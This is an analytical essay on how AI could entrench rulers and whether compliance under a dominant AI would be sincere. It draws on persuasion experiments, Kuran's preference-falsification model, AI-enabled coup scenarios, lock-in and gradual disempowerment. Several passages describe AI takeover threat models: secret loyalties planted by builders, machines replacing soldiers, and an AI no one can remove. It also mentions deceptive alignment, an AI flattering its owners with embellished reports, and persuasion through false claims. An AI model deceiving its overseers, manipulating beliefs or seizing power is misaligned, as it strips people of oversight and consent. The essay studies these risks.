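Surveillance and censorship act on what people show and see. A ruler would be safer if AI could change people's private preferences. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far on how well AI persuades. In its main experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

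People who talked to an AI moved about 13 to 14 points towards the position it defended, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. Ordinary people recruited online moved their partners by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions by 8.3. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

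The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people moved. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up, which would help a government defend a poor record.

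In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the same positions 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers hadn't originally planned this follow-up, but they found no sign that people's different reasons for dropping out explained the result.

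These people had nothing to fear from either answer, and some of the change lasted for months, so their private preferences probably changed, not just what they were willing to say. Assuming, very roughly, that one point on the researchers' scale equals a hundredth of Kuran's scale from government to opposition, a conversation defending the government would immediately raise the woman's threshold from 20 percent to 46 percent. Some months later it would be 24 percent. A ruler would therefore gain much more from persuading people during the week of a crisis than the year before, but governments such as Iran's also cut the internet during crises.

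A state chatbot would probably be less persuasive than the AI in these experiments. People would know the government ran it. They also have direct experience of their government, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue. Few citizens would volunteer for a 14-minute argument without payment. But an autocrat can censor opposing arguments, and hearing those afterwards may be part of why the AI's effect faded. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

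A ruler could also use AI to change what people believe about one another. The Russian survey experiments found that news of Putin's popularity could alter genuine support for him. A government that filled online forums with fake supporters might have a similar effect without convincing anyone that it governed well. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, and a public that learned of the fakes might discount real supporters too.

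### What citizens can do with the same tools

Steven Feldstein, who studies digital repression at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* that people once called the internet a "liberation technology". AI could revive some of the hopes behind that name. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion may help small groups of activists against richer opponents. The same models that search for coded criticism can generate new codes and translate a protester's account for foreign readers within seconds.

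AI might help most by showing people what others think. Yang describes "alignment assemblies", in which ordinary citizens deliberate, partly online, so that developers can learn their preferences and use them to train AI. A similar process under a dictatorship could show people how many of their neighbours share their doubts, as the Saudi experiment did for husbands. An AI interviewer could also survey thousands of people without any human hearing their answers. But people would answer truthfully only if they believed the police could not read the records, and the interviewer can't prove that.

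Citizens could use software to coordinate. In Kuran's country of ten, two people would each join a protest if one more person did, but neither knows about the other. An app that collected sealed pledges, and revealed them only once there were enough, would bring both out. This needs cryptography more than AI, and the police could use AI to ruin it by filling the app with thousands of convincing false pledges and arresting whoever turned up. Golos, the Belarusian platform that checked the 2020 vote count, faced less of this danger because it asked people for photographs of ballots rather than a promise to take a risk. It exposed the fraud, but this did not bring Lukashenko down.

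The government also controls the networks these tools run on. The *China Salon Event Summary* from the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation, reports that programs for getting round China's internet blocks often work until a politically sensitive moment, when the authorities cut them off. It adds that the state has compromised many of these programs and can see what their users do. A dissident who relies on one may be safe only until the police decide to act on what they see.

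### A ruler who needs fewer people

Uprisings have often succeeded because soldiers stopped obeying. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, ask what would happen if machines did the soldiers' work. Even dictators depend on other people today, since armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack, and describe three ways in which such systems could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy:

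- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal only to him.
- Someone involved in building the AI could give it a secret loyalty that later users would struggle to detect.
- A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and so out-plan and out-fight everyone else.

Under Kuran's weighted average, automating part of the armed forces would make an uprising harder to win. Suppose again that the forces carry half the total weight in a country and that 90 percent of civilians oppose the government, so that 10 percent of the forces must change sides for the opposition to win. If machines that always obey the ruler carry half of the forces' weight, 20 percent of the remaining soldiers must change sides. If machines carry four-fifths of the forces' weight, half of the soldiers must change sides, and at nine-tenths, all of them must. Beyond that, the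 opposition cannot win even if every soldier changes sides.

That calculation assumes that the machines obey perfectly and that the people who run them don't matter. But the ruler would depend on engineers, chip suppliers and power stations, and he would have to wonder about the engineers' private preferences as he once did about his generals'. Identical machines would not wait to see what the others did, so no cascade could spread among them, but one stolen password could turn them all against him at once. Still, a small group of engineers is easier to watch and to pay well than an army, so he would probably be safer than a ruler who relies on conscripts.

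So far, governments have replaced only a little of this work. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Machines helped the police to identify people, but officers still made the arrests. In Iran, identification alone did not secure compliance. Police announced in April 2023 that they would use cameras to find women who broke the headscarf law and send them warnings, yet many women kept ignoring the law. When the government faced mass protests in January 2026, it relied on armed men and cut off the internet, which would have deprived its own surveillance systems of much of their data.

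The evidence that AI helps contain ordinary protest therefore comes from real events, but in one country and mostly with one technology. The experiments on persuasion are larger and better controlled, but none took place under a dictatorship. Claims that software can identify hidden opponents rest on Xu's comparison of counties and on theory, and Yang's test is evidence against them. Rule without human enforcers is still a forecast, and no government has trusted it enough to dismiss its riot police while its people remained hostile.

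## Would compliance with a dominant AI be real, and how could anyone tell?

A dominant AI is an AI system, or a group controlling one, so powerful that no rival can remove it or force it to change course. No such system exists, but people would live under one if a ruler trusted his machines enough to send the riot police home while the public was still hostile. People would probably obey it, and an observer could learn very little about their reasons from watching them.

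Imagine a city where a dominant AI allocates flats, jobs and hospital beds. Four residents keep its rules and praise it whenever someone asks. A nurse remembers the old city council and thinks the AI governs better. A plumber loathes it and is afraid of losing his flat. A retired teacher dislikes it too, but she thinks nothing will ever change, so she doesn't bother to object. A student has got his news and advice from the AI since childhood, and has picked up his good opinion of it there. Their answers would probably diverge only if circumstances changed:

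| Reason for obeying | In a truly secret ballot | If all penalties ended | If the AI turned out to be replaceable | After a year of independent news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (nurse) | For the AI | Goes on praising it | Defends it | Still for it, unless the news reveals real faults |
| Fear (plumber) | Against | Speaks out | Speaks out if the danger is small enough | Still against |
| Resignation (teacher) | Against, or a blank ballot | Probably stays quiet | Begins to object | Still against |
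| Views the AI has shaped (student) | For the AI | Goes on praising it | Defends it | May change his mind |

The plumber is falsifying his preference in Kuran's sense. The student isn't, because he would say the same thing in a secret ballot as he says in public. His acceptance is sincere, so anyone who objects to it has to object to how he came by it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) offers one standard. It argues that autonomy requires people to remain able to form, evaluate and revise their preferences, not just to have them satisfied. By that standard, the student's case depends on whether he ever had a fair chance to hear the arguments against the AI. He differs from the nurse in degree, since she got many of her opinions from parents and teachers who also had views to pass on.

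People's reasons for complying can also change while their conduct stays the same. The plumber may praise the AI in front of his children for so long that they grow up believing him, as Kuran expected to happen when a generation never hears the silenced view. Children who then told a survey that they supported the AI would be sincere.

### Who could judge?

The AI itself would be best placed to tell whether compliance was real, because AI makes it far cheaper to watch a whole population, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns that software can predict political views from apparently innocent facts, such as how people like to communicate. Such a system might work out that a plumber loathes it even though he has never told anyone. But even a correct guess would convince nobody else,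 because a ruler's announcement that his people love him is weak evidence whether or not it is true.

An AI designed to rule only by consent would face a version of the dictator's dilemma. The more closely it watched people to find out what they really thought, the more reason they would have to pretend to support it.

If a small group controlled the AI, its members would learn about their subjects mostly from the AI's reports. East German officials embellished their reports, and an AI trained to satisfy its owners might do the same. The owners would also have to wonder whether the AI itself was only appearing to comply. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026), a preprint on whether a superintelligent system could govern legitimately, mentions the danger of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers wish during testing, then pursues other goals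 once it is in use. Rost does not compare this with preference falsification, but it could put the owners in much the same position towards their AI as Ceauşescu was in towards his officers.

People ruled by a dominant AI would know, more or less, what they themselves thought of it, but very little about what anyone else thought. They couldn't tell whether the praise they read online came from their neighbours or from software. Outsiders have often been the best judges of whether support for a regime was real, because they could question people whom the ruler had no power to punish. West German pollsters did this with East Germans after the Wall opened. Under an AI that ruled everywhere there would be no outsiders, and later historians would depend on whatever records it had kept.

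### Asking people, and telling them things

An anonymous poll works only if people believe it is anonymous. Even a list experiment stops protecting them if the AI already knows their answers to the harmless items. Suppose a woman is given the list with the bicycle, the football, the visit to the capital and support for the president, and her purchases, viewing habits and train tickets show that exactly two of the harmless items are true of her. If she answers "two", she has told the AI that she doesn't support the president. If she realises this, she will answer "three", and the list estimate will be no more accurate than one from a direct question.

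Pollsters could instead use a source of chance that leaves no record. In the simplest version, each person rolls a die in private, says yes on a 1 and no on a 6, and tells the truth on any other number. No single answer reveals with certainty what a person thinks. If 60 percent of the city supports the AI, about 57 percent will say yes (a sixth of everyone, plus two-thirds of the 60 percent), and pollsters can work back from 57 to 60. The method fails if a camera can see the die. It also fails if the AI collects the answers, since it could publish a false figure without any respondent knowing.

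Even a perfect poll would not separate the nurse from the student. To tell them apart, researchers would have to give some people a long period of news and argument that the AI had no part in. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang came close to running this test in an experiment published in 2019, in which they gave students at Beijing universities free tools to bypass China's internet blocks. Almost half of the students never used the tools, and access alone hardly changed what students read about politics. When the researchers also ran quizzes that rewarded some students for reading foreign news, those students read more of it, kept reading after the rewards stopped, and became more critical of the government over the following months.

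Fear can't explain much of that result, because the students had the tools and most had not been curious. The result suggests that people's views can depend on what they haven't read, and that an experiment can reveal this. Under a dominant AI the experiment would be harder to do well. The AI might control the networks, write some of the supposedly independent news, or choose who took part. It could also argue the other side in its daily conversations with the students. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned their participants again 5 to 10 months later, most of the AI's effect had worn off, but a person who talks to the AI every day never has months away from it. If the news came from a rival that wanted the AI gone, a change of mind would not show that the earlier opinion had been the manipulated one.

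### Speaking freely, and leaving

A ruler could promise that for a year nobody will suffer for anything they say. China's leaders invited criticism in 1956 and early 1957 under the slogan "let a hundred flowers bloom". After some hesitation, many intellectuals spoke up in the spring of 1957. That summer the party turned on them and labelled more than half a million people rightists. Many of those people lost their jobs or went to labour camps. Anyone who knows this story will hesitate the next time a ruler invites criticism.

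A dominant AI would find it harder than Mao Zedong did to convince people of a promise not to punish critics, because its records wouldn't fade and no court could hold it to its word. A careful person would worry about what might happen in the second year. If the first year passed without complaints, an observer couldn't tell whether people were content or waiting to see what happened to the first person who complained. Social pressure would also survive the amnesty. The husbands in the Saudi experiment feared their neighbours' opinion, which no government could have suspended.

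People could show what they think more convincingly by leaving, as East Germans did through Hungary, but they need somewhere to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects to a single world government partly because people it harmed could not "vote with their feet", and the same objection applies to an AI that ruled everywhere. An AI could meet it by leaving some territory to govern itself, but the number of people who stayed under AI rule would still be hard to interpret. If the AI ran the only good hospitals, even people who loathed it might stay for the medical care. Staying shows only that people prefer life under the AI to the alternatives, and a dominant AI greatly influences how good those alternatives are. The test would be fairer if those who left could take their share of society's wealth and medicines with them, though nobody has worked out what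 a fair share would be.

### A vote that could remove the ruler

A binding secret ballot improves on a poll because it gives people a reason to think carefully about their answer. In 1988 the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet held one on whether he should rule for another eight years. He had won a 1980 plebiscite with an official 67 percent, but the country then had no electoral registers and was under emergency rule, and his opponents never accepted the count. In 1988 there were registers, each side had fifteen minutes of television a night, and the opposition ran its own count. Pinochet lost, with about 56 percent voting against him.

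The conditions of the second vote probably did much to reveal the hidden opposition, although some Chileans had also changed their minds in the eight years between the two votes. Whether the result would bind Pinochet then depended on other people with power. On the night of the vote, before the government had conceded, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters he thought Pinochet had lost. Matthei and other members of the junta also refused to grant Pinochet emergency powers. Pinochet left the presidency in March 1990.

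Under a dominant AI there might be nobody like Matthei. Rost imagines rules that let human institutions override, suspend or dissolve the AI's role and require them to renew its mandate periodically, but he argues that a formal power to override means little if people cannot use it in practice. Voters who doubted that a "no" would bind the AI might not bother to cast one, or might fear being listed if they did. Even if the AI honestly bound itself in advance, people would still be voting on what it had told them. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), on referendums that citizens initiate, argues that AI makes such votes cheaper and more frequent but threatens their legitimacy through highly personalised persuasion and synthetic content. A secret ballot would therefore reveal the plumber's hidden opposition but not whether the student's vote was his own.

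### When machines carry most of the weight

Kuran credits the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume with an early version of the idea that rulers' power depends on what people think. Hume wrote that the sultan of Egypt could drive his harmless subjects like animals but had to lead his soldiers by their opinion. Kuran's weighted average expresses this idea in numbers, and it can also show what happens when a ruler no longer needs the soldiers' opinion. The example that follows is invented, and Kuran never applied his weights to machines.

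Suppose that machines which always support the ruler hold 0.9 of the weight that keeps him in power. All the people in the country, including his generals and engineers, hold the remaining 0.1. If every one of them openly opposes him, collective sentiment is

Y = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

In Kuran's model the opposition takes over when Y rises above 0.5, and even unanimous human opposition would leave Y far below 0.5. More generally, if the machines hold a share m of the weight, the opposition needs more than 0.5 / (1 − m) of the weight that people hold.

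| Weight held by machines | Most that human opposition can reach | Share of human weight the opposition needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | more than 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | more than 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | more than 83% |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | more than 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | out of reach |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | out of reach |

At a machine weight of 0.2, a ruler with many secret opponents is in much the same danger as the Shah was. At 0.5 or above, hidden opposition no longer means his rule is fragile. Even if everyone wanted him gone, discovered at once that everyone else did too, and filled every square in the country, they could still fail to remove him.

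Kuran's measure of revolutionary potential is misleading in this country. Suppose the people's open opposition would tip at a weighted share of 0.02 and then rise to its maximum of 0.1. Kuran divides the increase, 0.08, by the largest possible shift, which is now only 0.1. The result is 0.8, the same as for his example of a country where one rumour could set off a unanimous revolt. A small push would indeed lead people to speak out, as the figure implies, but the ruler would be unaffected.

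They might not speak out at all. The woman in the earlier example has a private preference of 1, and for her applauding was worth 1.6 plus the government's share of support, while protesting was worth 2.2 plus the opposition's share. Even if everyone else in the country protested, the opposition's share would still be only 0.1 and the government's 0.9. She would get 2.5 from applauding and 2.3 from protesting, so she would go on applauding, and a whole nation of people like her would applaud forever. This assumes people respond to weighted shares, as they do in Kuran's equations. But part of the gain from joining a side is company, which machines presumably don't provide. If people responded to the number of human beings in the square, she might well protest, along with everybody else. The same universal hatred could therefore produce no protest at all or a permanent demonstration, and the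 ruler would be equally safe either way.

Nobody knows how to measure such weights, and 0.9 may be unrealistic for a long time, because part of the machines' weight belongs to the engineers and suppliers who keep them running. If two-thirds of the 0.9 depended on workers who could go on strike, the machines would hold 0.3 and people 0.7, and the opposition would need about 71 percent of the human weight. An AI that needed this much human cooperation would be exposed to the same pressures that brought down the Tsar and Ceauşescu, and its fall could be just as unexpected.

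The machines might also disagree with one another. If the 0.9 were split equally among three systems and one of them sided with a united population, the opposition would reach 0.4 and fail. If two did, it would reach 0.7 and win. Rost thinks superintelligent rule could work only with several systems that check one another, and this arithmetic is a reason to agree with him. But people's consent would matter only as long as the systems disagreed.

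Kuran warned that measuring revolutionary potential would interfere with it, because announcing a high reading might set off a revolution or prompt the government to prevent one. An ordinary dictator therefore has good reason not to hold an honest poll. A ruler whose machines hold 0.9 of the weight could publish the worst possible poll and stay in power. If he refused to allow independent tests, he would have less excuse than Honecker did, though he might still argue that publishing the results would lead people to die in hopeless uprisings. This inference depends on the ruler knowing how safe he is, and no published source appears to draw it.

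### Why a long calm shows so little

People often take a long period without unrest as a sign that a government has its people's support. Consider three countries under the same AI. In the first, the people are content. In the second, they hate the AI, but its machines would easily defeat them. In the third, they hate it and could overthrow it if enough of them moved at once. Suppose the chance of serious unrest is 1 percent a year in each of the first two countries and 5 percent in the third. An observer who doesn't know which country he is looking at starts by thinking the three equally likely.

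After thirty calm years, he should lower the chance that he is looking at the third country from 33 to about 13 percent, and raise the chances of the other two to about 44 percent each. The calm is some evidence that the AI isn't about to fall. But it doesn't help him tell whether people are content or merely outmatched, and more calm years wouldn't either, because people would be quiet in both cases.

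Calm is equally weak evidence of hidden hatred. Calm is normal even in the third country, because cascades are possible but rare, as *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* puts it. Thirty years is also long enough for the population to change, since the plumber's generation would be retiring and the student's would be running the city.

### Could rule of this kind last indefinitely?

*The totalitarian threat*, a 2008 chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan, argues that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, which killed over 100 million civilians, needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power. Most of it, he argues, served to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. If he is right, a ruler who didn't want to remake people, or who could do it by conversation instead of terror, would need much less violence. The absence of visible cruelty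 under a dominant AI would then be poor evidence of consent. Caplan was not writing about AI persuasion, so this extension of his argument is not his.

In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan argued that succession is the key to how long a totalitarian state lasts. Each new leader may believe in the system a little less than the last. A state with freer rivals must let its future leaders see the outside world or fall behind, and what they see demoralises them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives Nikita Khrushchev's retreat from Stalin's methods as an example. Caplan concluded that the great dangers were any technology that solved the problem of succession and any move towards world government, and that better surveillance would add to them. He put the chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years, and then last at least a thousand more, at 5 percent.

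Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman took the argument much further in their 2022 report *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do roughly everything the human mind can. They argue that a future institution could write down its goals in digital form, keep many copies, and have its AI systems compare the copies to correct errors. Its officials would never age, and it could store the minds of the systems that first interpreted its goals and consult them later. If such an institution had no serious rivals, they think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. In Caplan's terms, this would solve the problem of succession. But the report is about whether the institution could last, not whether anyone under it agrees with it.

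Others doubt that things would go so far. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the danger serious but notes that it requires several unlikely steps. A regime would have to dominate a large part of the world, either by conquest or by taking over a great power, and then entrench itself. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who argues that AI could make this century the most important in history, names lock-in as a weak point in his case. He calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later filled part of this gap, at least on the engineering. It is less convincing on politics because it starts from an institution that is already dominant.

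### Losing influence without being forced

People could also come under an AI's rule without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people. This can happen without any hostile decision, since firms automate to keep up with competitors and governments automate to save money. Kulveit and his colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent.

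In the invented example, this would mean machine weight rising gradually from 0 to 0.9 while nobody's public or private preferences changed. Kulveit and his colleagues don't put it this way, but the example shows why a study of public opinion could miss the whole process. Sincere support for the government might stay at 90 percent throughout while people lost the power to withdraw it.

Citizens might even approve each transfer of power to an AI. Rost describes how legislatures that saw an AI do well in one field might sensibly hand it another, and then another. Each transfer would be democratic, but together they would empty the lower levels of government. People who consented to each step might never have consented to the result, which nobody would have asked them about. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, on Schneier on Security, describes a similar process already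 under way on a small scale, with AI changing democratic government step by step, largely without people noticing or consenting. An elected government can still cancel these services, so they are evidence of inattention rather than of lost power.

### Sincere and deserved acceptance

Perhaps the nurse is right and most people would agree with her. Kuran's theory does not imply that everyone who praises a ruler is pretending, and an AI that ended hunger and queues might earn real gratitude.

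Rost thinks the argument from results is the strongest case for AI government and shouldn't be dismissed. He takes one version from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People must be able to judge the authority's record, even if they don't understand its reasoning. Central banks work roughly like this. Few voters can follow a decision on interest rates, but anyone can see whether prices are rising, and legislators can replace the bank's leaders.

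Rost sees two obstacles to judging an AI far more capable than people. It would change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it, and it could foresee and influence the measures people used to judge it. For example, an AI judged by hospital waiting times might change what counts as waiting. Catching this would require someone to check the measures, which takes abilities that people lack.

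His objection applies more strongly to national statistics than to what people experience directly. A mother knows without any statistics that her child survived an illness, and an AI couldn't easily fake millions of such experiences. She can't know whether another ruler would have done better, but voters in democracies rarely know that either.

Even good results might not be enough to justify an AI's rule. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that knowing better than others does not give anyone the right to rule them. Philip Pettit's stricter theory of freedom holds that people are unfree under any power that could interfere with them at will, however kindly it behaves, unless they can effectively control it. On Pettit's view, the nurse's acceptance could be sincere and well informed and still not make the AI's rule acceptable. Rost admits that his criteria come from democratic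 and republican thought, and someone who judges rulers purely by results need not accept them, though that person would still need an independent check on the results.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats resistance to an AI system as a sign that nobody authorised the system properly, that its reasons are opaque, or that people cannot challenge its decisions. It recommends publicly written rules, reasons addressed to the people affected, and credible review of decisions. Without these, it predicts a cycle of resistance and backlash, ending in systems that perform well but nobody can govern because the public refuses to recognise their authority.

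This is sensible advice for governments that still need their citizens. But it relies on people being able to resist openly, so the warning sign never appears where they are afraid to. The predicted backlash also requires people to have enough weight for their refusal to matter. At a machine weight of 0.9, they could refuse to recognise the AI's authority for generations without stopping it from allocating the flats.
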